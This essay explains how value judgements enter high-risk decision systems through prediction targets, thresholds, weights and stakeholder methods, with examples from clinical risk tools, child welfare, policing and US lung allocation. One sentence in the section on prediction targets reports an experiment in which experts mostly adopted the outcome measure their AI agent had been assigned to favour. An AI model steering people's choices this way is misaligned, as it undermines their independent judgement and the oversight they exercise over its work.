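# Value-sensitive design and explicit moral trade-offs in AI systems for high-risk decisions

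## Where moral trade-offs sit in a decision system

Hospitals, courts, schools and welfare agencies use computer systems to help decide who receives an organ, which school admits a child, which family a social worker visits and which suspect stays in custody. These decisions are high-risk in the sense that they can seriously affect a person's life, health, rights or opportunities, which is broader than the term's meaning in AI legislation. Some of the systems use machine learning, in which a program derives its own rules from past cases. Others are simpler statistical models, or points systems that a committee wrote by hand. All of them give up some of one good thing for more of another, for instance by accepting needless operations in order to miss fewer cancers. Often nobody has stated how much of one to give up for the other. Designers who practise value-sensitive design, a family of methods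 that Batya Friedman and colleagues began, ask people to state this before anyone builds the system.

### Goals, values, preferences and constraints

A goal is something a particular system should bring about, such as fewer deaths on a transplant waiting list. A moral value is something people hold to matter ethically wherever it comes up, such as fairness or saving lives. *Responsible Autonomy* (Dignum, 2017) describes values as desirable ends that apply beyond any one situation and that people use as criteria for choosing between actions. A preference is something a person wants without thinking that ethics requires it of anyone, as when a parent prefers the school nearest home or a nurse prefers software with fewer alerts. The distinction is not always clear, since many people consider respect for a patient's preferences a moral value in its own right. It still matters, because a designer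 who treats everything people say they want as a moral value may end up designing for convenience.

A hard constraint is a rule that the system may not break, whatever the gain. *Resolving Ethics Trade-offs in Implementing Responsible AI* (Sanderson, Schleiger and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of turning the principle of justice into a ban on using ethnicity or gender to distribute access to resources. A constraint differs from a value with a very large weight, because a big enough gain elsewhere can outweigh any finite weight.

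Statements of value rarely settle what a system should do. In *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, a review of 172 articles on aligning AI with human values, McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025) criticise guidelines for too often describing values in vague terms, which developers then have to interpret. Sanderson and colleagues add that when an organisation has no policy, individual team members resolve conflicts between values ad hoc, influenced by their personal preferences and biases. They make these choices in parts of the work that look purely technical.

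### The outcome the system predicts

Someone has to choose what the system predicts, and the available data rarely contain the thing people care about. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, describe a widely used healthcare algorithm that predicted spending as a stand-in for medical need. It predicted spending about equally well for Black and White patients. But Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same risk score, because the relationship between spending and need differs between the two groups. A hospital that used that score to allocate extra care would have favoured White patients over equally sick Black patients, though no one had written down such a priority.

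The Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which helps welfare workers in Pennsylvania assess reports of child maltreatment, has a similar gap. According to *AI Mismatches* (2025), the tool estimates how likely a child is to enter foster care within two years. That is a prediction of what the authorities will do, and a child can be harmed without being placed in care. *AI Narrative Breakdown* (2026) points out that a predictive policing forecast that took account of the money lost to crime would mark business and financial districts as the main hot spots. An employer who wants software to find "good employees" must first define the term, and *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) warns that the definition can introduce discrimination.

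Past decisions cause a subtler version of the problem. A child-welfare agency wants to know the risk to a child if it does nothing, which Zhang and Coston write as E[Y(0) | X], the expected outcome without intervention for a child with characteristics X. A model fitted to all the agency's records instead estimates E[Y | X], the expected outcome under whatever past workers chose to do. If services helped some children do well, the model rates similar children as low-risk, and the tool steers help away from those who would benefit from it. One remedy is to train only on cases where the agency did not intervene. That works if X captures everything that influenced both the past decisions and the outcomes, and if the records include untreated cases of every relevant kind.

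AI coding assistants increasingly make this choice. Zhang and Coston asked 11 language models from OpenAI and Anthropic to write such prediction code. Without a hint, the six older models never made the correction in the child-welfare and healthcare tasks. The five newer ones made it in 23% of their child-welfare responses and 2% of their healthcare responses. When the prompt stated the target, the assumption and the procedure, the success rate rose to 99–100%. Analysts may not catch the error either. Zhang and Coston cite an Anthropic experiment in which 92% of experts picked the outcome measure that their AI agent had been randomly assigned to favour.

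### The decision threshold, with numbers

Suppose the outcome is right and the tool gives each case a probability of harm, p. Someone must still decide how high p has to be before the tool flags the case. Let C_fp be the cost of a false alarm (a false positive) and C_fn the cost of a missed case (a false negative), where "cost" covers any kind of harm and not only money. Flagging the case has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_fp, since the alarm is false with probability 1 − p. Leaving it alone has an expected cost of p × C_fn. Flagging is the better choice when

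p > C_fp / (C_fp + C_fn).

The formula also works in reverse, so any threshold t implies that a missed case is (1 − t)/t times as bad as a false alarm. A threshold of 0.10 implies that it is nine times as bad, and a threshold of 0.25 implies that it is three times as bad. Someone who raises the threshold from 0.10 to 0.25 therefore cuts the relative importance of a missed case to a third of what it was, perhaps without knowing it.

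Correct decisions can also lead to harm. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* (Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues, 2019) gives an example using ADNEX, a statistical model (a form of logistic regression) that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. The paper measures harm as the percentage of patients who die or become severely ill: 95 for a missed cancer, 5 for a needless intervention, 15 for a cancer found and treated, and 0 for a benign tumour left alone. Finding a cancer therefore has a benefit of 95 − 15 = 80, and the risk threshold for intervening is 5/(5 + 80), or about 6%. Strictly, the ratio that sets the threshold compares the harm of a false alarm with the benefit of catching a case.

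Their data show how a threshold affects patients. The table converts their error rates into numbers per 1,000 women, of whom 410 have cancer, the same proportion as in their data set.

| Threshold | False alarms that equal one missed cancer | Missed cancers | Needless interventions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6% | 16 | 8 | 230 |
| 10% | 9 | 12 | 177 |
| 20% | 4 | 29 | 118 |
| 31% | 2.2 | 49 | 89 |
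| 50% | 1 | 98 | 59 |

Moving from 10% to 20% spares 59 women a needless intervention and misses 17 more cancers. Someone who holds a missed cancer to be nine times as bad counts that as a loss of 153 against a gain of 59, and stays at 10%. At three times as bad, which is what a threshold of 25% implies, the loss is only 51 and the move is worth making. The two people can agree on every medical fact. The 31% row is where the total number of errors is smallest, and an analyst who simply minimises errors will land there, having assumed that both kinds are equally bad. (With perfectly calibrated probabilities, meaning ones that match observed frequencies, the formula would put that analyst at 50%.)

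The threshold depends on who chooses it. For ADNEX, experts often recommend 10%, according to Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, but clinicians from different countries gave thresholds from 5% to 40%. A clinician who chooses 5% would accept 19 false alarms to find one cancer, while one who chooses 40% would accept only three to find two, a more than twelvefold difference in false alarms per cancer found. A threshold of 25% is within that range, and no statistical argument rules it out. These answers came from clinicians. Wynants and colleagues note that physicians' judgements tend to differ from patients', and they think patients' views ultimately matter more.

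In other cases a default determines the choice. The software for examining machine-learning models described in *The What-If Tool* (2019) sets the cost ratio to 1.0 unless the user enters another value. Standard logistic regression software does much the same, and *Using Regression Kernels to Forecast A Failure to Appear in Court* (2014) objects that this usually contradicts what the people concerned want. For its own forecasts, that paper provisionally treats a false alarm as twice as bad as a missed case, which puts the threshold at two thirds. *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* notes that clinical guidelines often favour round numbers because people remember them.

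A decision threshold depends partly on facts, so people can disagree about where to set it without disagreeing morally. *From Confidence Scores to Decision Consequences* (2026), which covers the detection of an irregular heartbeat, reports that the best threshold falls from 0.381 to 0.218 when the assumed probability of a stroke rises from 2.5% to 5.5%.

### The objective the system optimises

The same ratio can be applied earlier, in the objective, the quantity that training maximizes or minimizes. A developer can weight each missed case nine times as heavily during training and then flag everyone who scores above 0.5. In the ideal case, this flags exactly the people whom a model trained without the weighting would flag at a threshold of 0.10. If a second team, unaware of the weighting, also lowers the threshold to 0.10, the two adjustments multiply. The system then flags anyone with a true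 risk above about 1.2%, as if a missed case were 81 times as bad as a false alarm rather than nine.

Researchers disagree about whether preferences belong in training. *Nested Conformal Prediction Sets for Classification with Applications to Probation Data* (2021) argues that they do, because forecasts otherwise misrepresent how much different errors matter. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) sets out the alternative of training for accurate probabilities and applying preferences afterwards. It cites a finding that weighted objectives can weaken the incentive to learn and so produce worse predictors, even when judged by those same objectives. The second approach is attractive to an outsider who wants to check the value judgement, because that judgement is one number at the end, and anyone can change it without retraining the model.

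A dispute over a forecasting tool in Philadelphia shows how hard the first approach can be to check. The city's probation department judged a homicide or attempted homicide by someone under its supervision to be ten times as bad as needlessly holding a person in prison. Richard Berk and colleagues built a random forest, a machine-learning method that combines the votes of many decision trees. They took it to respect the department's ratio because it made about ten false alarms for every missed case. Seed (2009), in *The use of cost information when defining critical values*, replied that the ratio of error counts is not the ratio of how bad the errors are. A ten-to-one judgement means flagging anyone whose risk exceeds 1/11, about 9%. On new data the forest raised 2,193 false alarms and missed 198 cases. Counting each missed case as ten false alarms gives a weighted total of 2,193 + 10 ×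 198 = 4,173, whereas flagging nobody would have given 3,480. By the department's stated values, the tool did worse than having no tool, though Seed did not propose flagging nobody as a policy.

Police in Durham, England, used the same method for their Harm Assessment Risk Tool, which sorts arrested people by their risk of offending over the next two years. Sheena Urwin, the force's head of criminal justice, says in the University of Cambridge's *Helping police make custody decisions using artificial intelligence* that "not all errors are equal". The article reports that the tool is 98% accurate at avoiding the most dangerous error, meaning that about 2% of the people it rated low-risk went on to commit a serious offence. The validation in Urwin's thesis, *Algorithmic Forecasting of Offender Dangerousness for Police Custody Officers* (2016), also shows that the tool rated only 53% of the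 people who committed a serious offence as high-risk, and most of the rest as "moderate". Urwin writes that the force decided the cost ratios, but the "cost ratios" in the thesis's results are again ratios of error counts.

### Weights, and other ways to make values comparable

Many systems rank people on several criteria and make the trade-off through the weights they assign. The effect of a weight depends on the range over which the system measures its criterion. For example, a score might give 60% of its points to expected survival, on a scale from 0 to 12 months, and 40% to waiting time, on a scale from 0 to 10 years. One extra month of survival is then worth 1.25 years of waiting. If an engineer extends the waiting scale to 20 years and the published weights stay the same, one month is worth 2.5 years.

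Weighting values is difficult because people must say how much more one matters than another. Sanderson and colleagues doubt that anyone can put a precise number on something like a degree of egalitarianism. Ranking values only requires people to put them in order, but a strict ranking commits them to the view that no amount of a lower value makes up for even a small loss of a higher one.

The difference between strict ranking and weighting is clearer when resources are scarce. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) compares the two rules for groups of people who compete for a public resource. If three groups of 10, 20 and 70 people, in order of need, compete for 20 housing places, strict ranking gives a place to everyone in the first group, half of the second and no one in the third. If weights instead reserve 50%, 30% and 20% of the places for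 the three groups, everyone in the first group still gets a place, as do 30% of the second and about 6% of the third. With only 10 places, ranking still houses the whole first group and no one else. Weighting gives some places to every group but leaves half of the neediest people without one.

People can also set minimum levels, such as "the test must find at least 90% of cancers". They then decide what is good enough on each value without explicitly comparing values, but the minimums still imply a comparison. Van Calster and colleagues point out that a 90% minimum can require very different thresholds depending on the model and the population. In the ADNEX data the threshold falls between 20% and 31%, which implies that a missed cancer is two to four times as bad as a false alarm. A weaker model would need a lower threshold to meet the same minimum, which would imply a higher ratio. Minimum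 levels also don't determine which option to choose when several meet them all or when none does. And some values may be incomparable, meaning that neither ranks above the other and they are not equal. In that case, no ranking or weighting of them would be correct.

### What makes a value judgement auditable

A value judgement is auditable if an outsider can trace a decision back to it and check that the system follows it. This requires a record of whom the developers asked, what those people said, how the developers combined the answers, and where the system uses the result. The record needs a separate entry for the method of combining answers because the method can change the trade-off. If five clinicians propose thresholds of 5%, 10%, 10%, 20% and 40%, the median is 10% and the mean is 17%. A missed case counts nine times as much as a false alarm if the developers use the median, and about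 five times as much if they use the mean.

Dignum describes a hierarchy for the last part of the record, in which each technical requirement serves a norm and each norm serves a value. An auditor can follow those links in both directions. Sanderson and colleagues would add the reasons for giving one value priority over another, so that the developers are not the only ones who know them. Even a brief record helps. Seed could test the Philadelphia tool against the department's values because the ten-to-one ratio had been published.

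Asking people what they want before the system is built can change the outcome it predicts and the data its developers collect. An audit of the finished system can compare it with what people say they want, but by then the outcome and the data have been chosen, and often only the thresholds and weights are easy to change.

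## A heart-failure risk tool and the methods of value-sensitive design

When someone with heart failure comes to an emergency department, a doctor has to decide whether that person can safely go home. A European research project is developing an AI tool that predicts cardiovascular risk and could inform such decisions. The project invited 11 people with heart failure to help design the tool. *Strategic Patient Involvement in Medical AI Co-Design* (Arbelaez Ossa, Boonstra and colleagues, 2026) describes their co-design workshop. In co-design, the people whom a technology affects work on it with its developers. This approach overlaps with value-sensitive design (VSD), whose methods help clarify what the workshop achieved and what it left undecided.

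Batya Friedman and colleagues have been developing VSD since the mid-1990s, in projects on consent in web browsers, the security of implanted medical devices and information systems for societies recovering from mass violence. *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods* (Friedman, Hendry and Borning, 2017) describes 14 methods and defines a value as whatever is important to people in their lives, "with a focus on ethics and morality". Critics have concentrated on the looseness of this definition, which does not separate moral values from preferences.

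### Three kinds of investigation

A VSD project combines conceptual, empirical and technical investigations. In the conceptual part, designers work out whom the technology affects and which values are at stake, and write a working definition of each value, usually a few sentences long. In the empirical part, they use interviews, surveys, observation or experiments to find out what the people concerned think. In the technical part, they examine how existing technology helps or hinders the values, or create a new design that serves them better. The order is not fixed, and designers may return to their definitions when a prototype exposes a conflict nobody had noticed.

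For a heart-failure tool, the conceptual work might begin by defining "safety". A patient who dies at home the day after discharge was plainly not safe there, but it is less clear whether safety also covers the infections and loss of strength that a needless hospital stay can cause. Interviews could show how patients weigh these risks, and a technical study could check whether emergency departments record the information that patients consider relevant.

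Direct questions such as "What is privacy?" often fail because people hold many ideas that they cannot put into words on request. Friedman and colleagues recommend describing a concrete situation, asking for a judgement about it and then asking "Why?", sometimes more than once. An older person who dislikes video monitoring at home might first say that relatives can know that a visitor has come but should not know who it is. Asked "Why?" again, the person might explain that the visitor is a new friend and that this is none of the family's business. The first answer shows a tension between reassuring the family and keeping some things private, and the second shows what privacy means to this person.

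Designers can also learn what people value by asking them to write stories. In one project, researchers asked homeless young people to write about how a mobile phone could keep someone safe. One young man wrote that a phone might not protect someone, because a person who calls the police about a crime could get beaten up for it later.

Designers also have values of their own, which can enter the design unnoticed. The developers of UrbanSim, a simulation for planning land use and transport, leaned towards protecting the environment, but the project was committed to treating environmental and economic concerns even-handedly. The team wrote down their own values separately from the project's and scheduled regular design reviews to check that the project's values were guiding the work.

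### Direct and indirect stakeholders

Direct stakeholders use the system, and indirect stakeholders are affected by it without using it. If only doctors see the output of a heart-failure tool, the doctors are direct stakeholders and the patients are indirect ones, although the patients have far more to lose. Other indirect stakeholders might include the spouse who will care for a discharged patient and the next person waiting for a bed. A person can belong to both groups, such as a planner who uses UrbanSim and also lives in the city.

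Direct stakeholders are usually easy to list. For indirect stakeholders, Friedman and colleagues suggest listing as many groups as possible, then giving priority to those the system affects strongly, particularly where a moral issue is involved, and to large groups it affects somewhat. Designers should give reasons both for including a group and for leaving one out. People who cannot take part need an advocate, and employees with little power need a safe way to speak.

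These rules still leave much to judgement. "Strongly affected" has no cut-off, and designers may have to weigh a small group that suffers greatly against a large group that suffers a little. Friedman and colleagues say that deciding which indirect stakeholders to set aside is one of the problems that still need better methods.

### Value dams and flows

After the interviews, designers often have more options than they can build, and stakeholders disagree about them. "Value dams and flows" is a heuristic for narrowing the options. Designers first remove any option that even a small share of stakeholders strongly opposes (the dams), then favour the remaining options that many stakeholders like (the flows).

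Suppose that 100 patients consider two ways of showing a risk estimate. Sixty like the first, but 12 strongly object to it. Forty-five like the second, and three strongly object. The first would win a vote. A dam at 10% rules out the first, so the second is chosen. A dam at 15% rules out neither, so the first is chosen. The method therefore gives strong objections more weight than broad approval, and the chosen percentage determines how much more. Projects have used roughly 7–10%, but Friedman and colleagues call the right threshold an open research question.

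In *Patients, Pacemakers, and Implantable Defibrillators* (2010), Denning, Borning and colleagues applied the technique to the security of implanted heart devices, where a mistake can kill. Some pacemakers and defibrillators accept wireless commands, and researchers had shown that an attacker with cheap home-made equipment could make one model deliver a large shock. A strong password would keep attackers out, but it could also keep out an emergency team that needs to switch the device off before an operation. Denning and colleagues showed 13 patients mock-ups of eight security systems, including a password engraved on a medical bracelet, wristbands that block strangers' commands while the patient wears them, and a password tattooed on the skin as a barcode.

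Security experts had repeatedly suggested the tattoo, since nobody can lose it. The researchers expected patients to dislike it, partly because of its association with the tattooing of concentration-camp prisoners, and included it to test that expectation. Patients did not want some of the technically workable systems, for reasons that included self-image and unwanted historical associations as well as safety. Denning and colleagues also changed the heuristic to look for a set of systems that would together suit most of the patients, rather than a single best system, while acknowledging that several systems are harder to regulate and pay for than one.

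Percentages mean little in groups this small. One person out of 13 is 7.7%, so a single strong objection removes an option if the dam threshold is 7% but not if it is 10%. This is troubling for high-risk decisions because one participant's reaction may determine which options thousands of later patients have. Counting objections also does not test whether they are well founded.

### From a value to a design requirement

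Once people have said what matters to them, someone has to turn it into instructions a programmer can follow. In 2013 the philosopher Ibo van de Poel proposed a "values hierarchy" for doing this. It has the same three levels as Dignum's, with values at the top, then norms, then design requirements. A norm states what the technology should or should not do to support a value, and a design requirement states how a particular product will comply with the norm.

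*Designing for Human Rights in AI* (Aizenberg and van den Hoven, 2020) illustrates the hierarchy with privacy. In a given setting, stakeholders might take privacy to require informed consent, confidentiality and a right to have one's data erased. Designers would then implement informed consent as an opt-in, so that the system processes nobody's data without explicit permission, and confidentiality as encryption that lets a computer work on data without decrypting them.

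Moving down the hierarchy is called specification, and it takes judgement. The concept of privacy does not entail an opt-in, and in another setting the same three norms might be insufficient or irrelevant. For the first step, van de Poel asks whether the norms are an appropriate response to the value and whether they are sufficient together. Each element must exist "for the sake of" the one above it. It can be a means to that element, a goal that contributes to it, or something that merely makes it possible or removes an obstacle to it.

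A requirement that nobody can connect to a value may be there for the developer's convenience, and a value with no requirement under it has had no effect on the product. The engineering standard IEEE 7000 requires a similar chain of records. A complete chain shows only that the developers had a reason for each step. Someone who thinks privacy requires more than an opt-in can use the hierarchy to identify the exact step they disagree with, but not to settle the disagreement.

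### What the patients designed

The co-design study had two stages. First, the 11 participants took an online course and attended a webinar on AI. Arbelaez Ossa and colleagues point out that patients can look at a health service and react to it, whereas nobody can see what a trained model has learned. The second stage was a two-day workshop with five sessions, organised around the design principles of FUTURE-AI, a guideline for trustworthy medical AI. In the final task, two groups worked separately to design their ideal tool.

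The patients had expected to comment on something that already existed, as patients in research projects usually do. Once they felt free to design, both groups turned the tool, which the developers had intended for clinicians, into one for patients. In VSD's terms, the patients changed themselves from indirect into direct stakeholders, which affects almost everything else about the design. A doctor can compare a predicted risk of death with experience of hundreds of other cases, while a patient may be alone when reading a prediction about their own death. Both groups therefore built emotional safeguards into their designs.

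They also agreed on most other points. They thought the tool should consider the whole person, not only the measurements doctors take in an emergency. It should describe the risk in words rather than numbers and suggest what to do next. The model should not make a prediction when it cannot make a reliable one. Explanations should come in layers, so that each patient can decide how much to find out.

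Some of these demands affect more than the tool's interface. Considering the whole person means collecting different data. Less obviously, describing risk in words still requires a threshold. If the tool recommends staying in hospital above a 5% risk of death, that threshold implies that a missed case is 19 times as bad as a needless stay. Using words keeps that judgement in the tool, but patients can no longer see it unless the developers publish the cut-off.

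Patients consulted by AI4HF, a separate European project on heart failure, asked for similar things. A release on AlphaGalileo reports that they wanted advice when they had a problem such as breathlessness and a tool that adapts to the individual, not just another calculator of their chance of hospitalisation or death. According to the European Society of Cardiology, AI4HF involved more than 200 people in its first two years. In the third round of consultation, the project asked for feedback on a first version of the tool, particularly its visual design, when there was less left to redesign.

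The agreement between the two groups in the 2026 study is encouraging but weaker evidence than it may look. All 11 people had taken the same course and worked through activities based on the same principles, and guidelines for trustworthy AI already emphasise explanation and reliability. Patients who can complete an online course and attend a two-day workshop are also probably not the sickest. The shift to a patient-facing tool is harder to explain this way because it went against the developers' own plan.

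It is also too early to say whether the workshop changed the tool. The designs are due to feed back into the project, but participants said that one workshop is not enough and that funding and rules often keep patients' ideas out of the final product. Yet Arbelaez Ossa and colleagues cite a finding that 85% of participatory AI projects involve stakeholders only once during development. Heaney-Huls and Dullabh (2026), in *Patient Engagement Strategies and Challenges in Patient-Centered Clinical Decision Support*, found related problems when they interviewed researchers from 12 US projects. Some groups of patients were underrepresented, some participants said little in group sessions, and teams lacked the staff to process what patients told them. The feedback was often not something developers could act on.

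### One demand, traced to a requirement

A values hierarchy can help with that last problem. Take the demand that the tool make no prediction when it cannot make a reliable one. One way to specify it would be this:

| Level | Content |
| --- | --- |
| Value | Avoiding harm |
| Norm | Do not give patients predictions that are too uncertain to act on |
| Requirement 1 | Withhold the prediction if the plausible range for the patient's risk includes the cut-off between going home and staying |
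| Requirement 2 | Tell the patient that there is no reliable prediction, and refer them to a doctor |
| Requirement 3 | Record each withheld prediction and the reason for it |

With a cut-off of 5%, the tool gives an answer for a patient whose risk is probably between 1% and 3%, but not for one whose risk could be anywhere from 2% to 12%, because the low end of that range favours going home and the high end favours staying. An outsider could check this rule against the tool's records. Someone still has to choose the number that defines "plausible". A 95% range is wider than an 80% range, so the tool withholds more predictions when it uses the 95% range.

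A different value at the top could produce a different tool. If the patients wanted honesty, the developers could show the whole range from 2% to 12% and explain how uncertain it is, but that might make things worse if the patients wanted protection from false alarm. The request alone fits both readings, so the developers would have to go back and ask why the patients made it.

### Moral values and wishes

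In 2010 the philosopher Noëmi Manders-Huits published a critique of VSD that several later proposals address. Her main objection is that designers who follow VSD use stakeholders' values as a guide to what they ought to do. The fact that people value something does not by itself justify it. If all 11 patients had agreed that heavy drinkers should wait longest for a hospital bed, their agreement would not have made the rule fair. Philosophers call the step from "people value this" to "this is valuable" a naturalistic fallacy.

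In practice, VSD therefore cannot reliably tell moral values from wishes. *Value-sensitive design and global digital health* notes that some authors have listed morning tea and a walk in the woods as values. *A Novel Pathway for Integrating Ethics into Digital Technology Design*, published in 2026, still finds VSD poorly equipped to separate defensible ethical values from what users prefer. The heart-failure workshop shows why this is difficult. A patient who does not want to see a number may find numbers unpleasant, or may be claiming a right to decide what to learn about their own death. The second reason should carry more weight against a doctor who wants the number on the screen.

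Manders-Huits also objects that VSD has no ethical theory, so designers have no principled reason for giving up some of one value for another when the two conflict. *Capability Sensitive Design for Health and Wellbeing Technologies* adds that VSD can obscure the voice of its practitioners. They choose whom to interview and how to interpret the answers, but the result appears to carry the moral authority of "the stakeholders". Friedman and colleagues now advise designers to state their background and values openly, which partly answers this second objection. Such statements help readers spot bias but give them no reason to accept the designers' trade-offs.

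### Adding ethics from outside

One response is to check each value for moral relevance at the start. *Value-sensitive design and global digital health* proposes that moral values are those that override others, while cost, user satisfaction and the like count only as factors in a trade-off. In most projects, this test would keep morning tea from counting as a moral value, though in a care home it might be the one part of the day a resident still controls. The test also requires designers to know which values override others before they sort them, which is a large part of what they were trying to find out.

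Other researchers want to supply the missing theory. Manders-Huits and Zimmer (2009), in *Values and Pragmatic Action*, had already described the difficulty of bringing ethics into two technical design teams. According to the review *Ethics and Values in Design*, they propose that a team state its ethical position and include a "values advocate", who deliberately builds values into the design. *Bridging the Theory-Practice Gap* reports an argument for "mid-level" theories, whose principles are specific enough to guide action and acceptable to people who disagree about the foundations of ethics. Capability-sensitive design, one attempt to supply a theory, judges a technology by what it enables people to do and to be. Yetim, in *Bringing Discourse Ethics to Value Sensitive Design*, instead proposes improving the discussion by giving participants structured ways to challenge each other's values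 and question who has been left out.

Umbrello and van de Poel (2021), in *Mapping value sensitive design onto AI for social good principles*, accept that stakeholders' values may not be ethically important, and that stakeholders may fail to mention values that are. They add that machine learning poses its own difficulty, because values agreed at the start could disappear from the system as it learns. For example, a tax office might train a model to pick out returns for extra checks, and exclude ethnicity from its inputs, along with postcodes, which may reveal ethnicity indirectly. The model may still learn a biased rule that nobody intended and that is hard to find.

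They propose combining three sources of values. The first is the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals, such as good health, which a system should promote as far as possible. The second is a list from the European Commission's expert group on AI: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability, meaning that people can understand the system and that someone is accountable for it. The system must respect these values, so they become constraints. Seven principles for socially beneficial AI, including testing in small steps and explanations suited to the person receiving them, serve as norms that connect the constraints to design requirements. The third source is the stakeholders and the particular setting, which supply further values and help determine what the general ones mean there. Because a model can change, the developers keep monitoring it after release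 and redesign it if necessary.

For a heart-failure tool, this would stop a team from dropping fairness just because no patient mentioned it. It also gives the constraints priority over goals such as saving more lives. Umbrello and van de Poel illustrate the process with a German app that collected health data during the COVID-19 pandemic. However, they applied it after the app was designed, so the example cannot show whether the process improves a product.

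Aizenberg and van den Hoven start from human rights. They put the values behind the European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights at the top of their hierarchy, with human dignity at the root and freedom, equality, solidarity and the right to life below it. Stakeholders then work out what those values require in a particular setting. Aizenberg and van den Hoven make dignity concrete through three ways of violating it: humiliating people, treating them merely as a means, and treating their contribution as superfluous. They treat these rights as moral values, so the resulting requirements can go further than the law.

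This gives designers a public reason to reject a stakeholder's wish to discriminate, which Manders-Huits found missing. But the reason is as much political as philosophical. Aizenberg and van den Hoven defend the Charter as the most widely shared set of values among EU members, and they acknowledge that human rights are controversial and that other societies may choose differently. Someone could still repeat the original objection by asking why widely shared values are the right ones.

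### When two requirements conflict

The patients wanted the tool to give no prediction when the prediction would be unreliable. Models tend to be least reliable for kinds of patients who were rare in their data, so those patients would go without a prediction more often. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 patients belong to groups that the data cover well and 100 to groups that the data cover badly. Under a strict reliability rule, 95% of the well-covered patients get a prediction, but only 60% of the badly covered patients do. For fairness, the developers also require the two rates to differ by no more than ten percentage points. A looser reliability rule would raise the rates to 97% and 88%, which meets this requirement. It would also give 46 more people a prediction that fails the strict rule, 28 of them from the badly covered groups.

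Both requirements belong in a hierarchy, one under avoiding harm and the other under fairness. Umbrello and van de Poel's order of priority doesn't rank one above the other, because both are constraints. Dignity doesn't settle the conflict either, since a person could object both to being misled and to being left out. Dams and flows might not produce an answer. If 12% of patients strongly object to silence and another 12% strongly object to unreliable predictions, a dam at 10% removes both options.

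Friedman and colleagues recommend looking for a better design within the limits set by such tensions, rather than treating them as a choice between two values. The design can include changes to the organisation around the technology, which are often the most practical option. The hospital could guarantee a prompt examination by a heart specialist to everyone for whom the tool makes no prediction. The developers could collect more data from the groups that the model works poorly for. Either change might greatly reduce the conflict. But specialists' time is scarce, and until the new data arrive, someone has to choose a reliability rule for current patients.

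For what remains, Friedman and colleagues advise further discussion among stakeholders, and they name the resolution of value tensions as an area where VSD still needs new methods. Discussion may end without agreement. *Parity and the Resolution of Value Conflicts in Design* uses the philosophical idea of parity, under which the two requirements would be incomparable. More information would then not necessarily show which should take priority. A committee could still assign numbers to the two requirements, as the US system for allocating donor lungs does with its criteria, but it could not get those numbers from VSD.

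## US lung allocation: public weights for a life-or-death ranking

When a donor's lungs become available in the United States, a computer ranks the people who could receive them, and the person at the top gets the first offer. Since 9 March 2023, it has ranked them by a single number from 0 to 100, the composite allocation score. The score adds up points for nine characteristics, including how soon a candidate will probably die without a transplant, how long the candidate will probably live with one, and how far the lungs would have to travel. A committee wrote this scoring rule. Two of its parts use statistical models of survival, and the committee used machine learning only to help with its planning. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which makes US transplant policy under federal supervision, has published the weights and much of the reasoning behind them.

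The score replaced a system of 36 classes defined by distance, age and blood type, in which medical need affected the order only within a class. Miller and Alcorn (2021), in *Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs*, a briefing for OPTN's Board, give an example. A candidate 251 nautical miles from the donor, with a compatible blood type, could never overtake one 249 miles away with an identical blood type, however much sicker the first candidate was. (All distances in this section are in nautical miles.)

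Before anyone could set weights, OPTN's lung committee had to decide which characteristics should count. It drew most of these from federal regulations, which require allocation policies to rank people by medical urgency, avoid futile transplants, promote access and place organs efficiently. The regulations also forbid using a candidate's home or hospital location except where those requirements demand it, so distance could affect the score only as a matter of efficiency. The committee asked the public how much each characteristic should count.

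### Turning comparisons into weights

OPTN used the analytic hierarchy process, which Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s. Participants compare criteria in pairs rather than stating weights directly. For each pair, they say which criterion matters more and rate by how much, from 1 (equally important) to 9 (extremely more important). The method treats each rating as a ratio.

Suppose someone rates urgency as twice as important as survival after the transplant and six times as important as efficiency, and rates survival as three times as important as efficiency. The comparison matrix records how many times as much the criterion in each row counts as the one in each column:

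| | Urgency | Survival | Efficiency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Urgency | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Survival | 1/2 | 1 | 3 |
| Efficiency | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1 |

The first column adds up to 1.667, and dividing each entry by that total gives the weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The other two columns give the same weights because the answers are consistent with each other. If urgency counts twice as much as survival, and survival three times as much as efficiency, then urgency must count six times as much as efficiency.

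Suppose the same person says that urgency is only twice as important as efficiency and leaves the other answers unchanged. The columns now imply different weights, so the method uses the weights that best fit the whole matrix. These weights, w, are the matrix's principal eigenvector, which means that multiplying the matrix by w gives w times a single number, λ. The weights are about 0.48, 0.35 and 0.17. With n criteria, λ equals n when the answers are perfectly consistent and is larger when they aren't. In this example, n is 3 and λ is 3.136.

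The consistency check turns that excess into a ratio. The consistency index is (λ − n)/(n − 1), or 0.068 here. Random answers about three criteria give an average index of about 0.58, so the ratio is 0.068/0.58, or 0.12. Saaty's rule of thumb is to re-examine the answers when the ratio is above 0.10.

The check does not show which answer was the mistake, and this matters more than the number. Changing "urgency against efficiency" back to 6 restores the weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. But the person could equally well have meant that survival and efficiency are equally important, which gives 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. The first answer could also be the wrong one. If urgency is only two thirds as important as survival, the weights are 0.33, 0.5 and 0.17, and survival comes first. Only the person who gave the answers can choose between these corrections.

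The scale can also make coherent views look inconsistent. Someone who thinks A is nine times as important as B, and B nine times as important as C, should rate A at 81 against C, but the scale stops at 9. Answering 9 gives that person a consistency ratio of 0.48, four times as bad as the ratio for the muddled answers above.

### What 196 people wanted

The exercise was open to anyone until the beginning of October 2020, and 196 people took part. Alcorn (2020), in *Continuous Distribution of Lungs Summer 2020 Prioritization Exercise*, reports that 44% were professionals at transplant hospitals and 31% were patients or their relatives. Most of the patients and relatives were transplant recipients or members of a recipient's family, so people still waiting for lungs had little input. The people the old policy had failed worst had died and could not take part.

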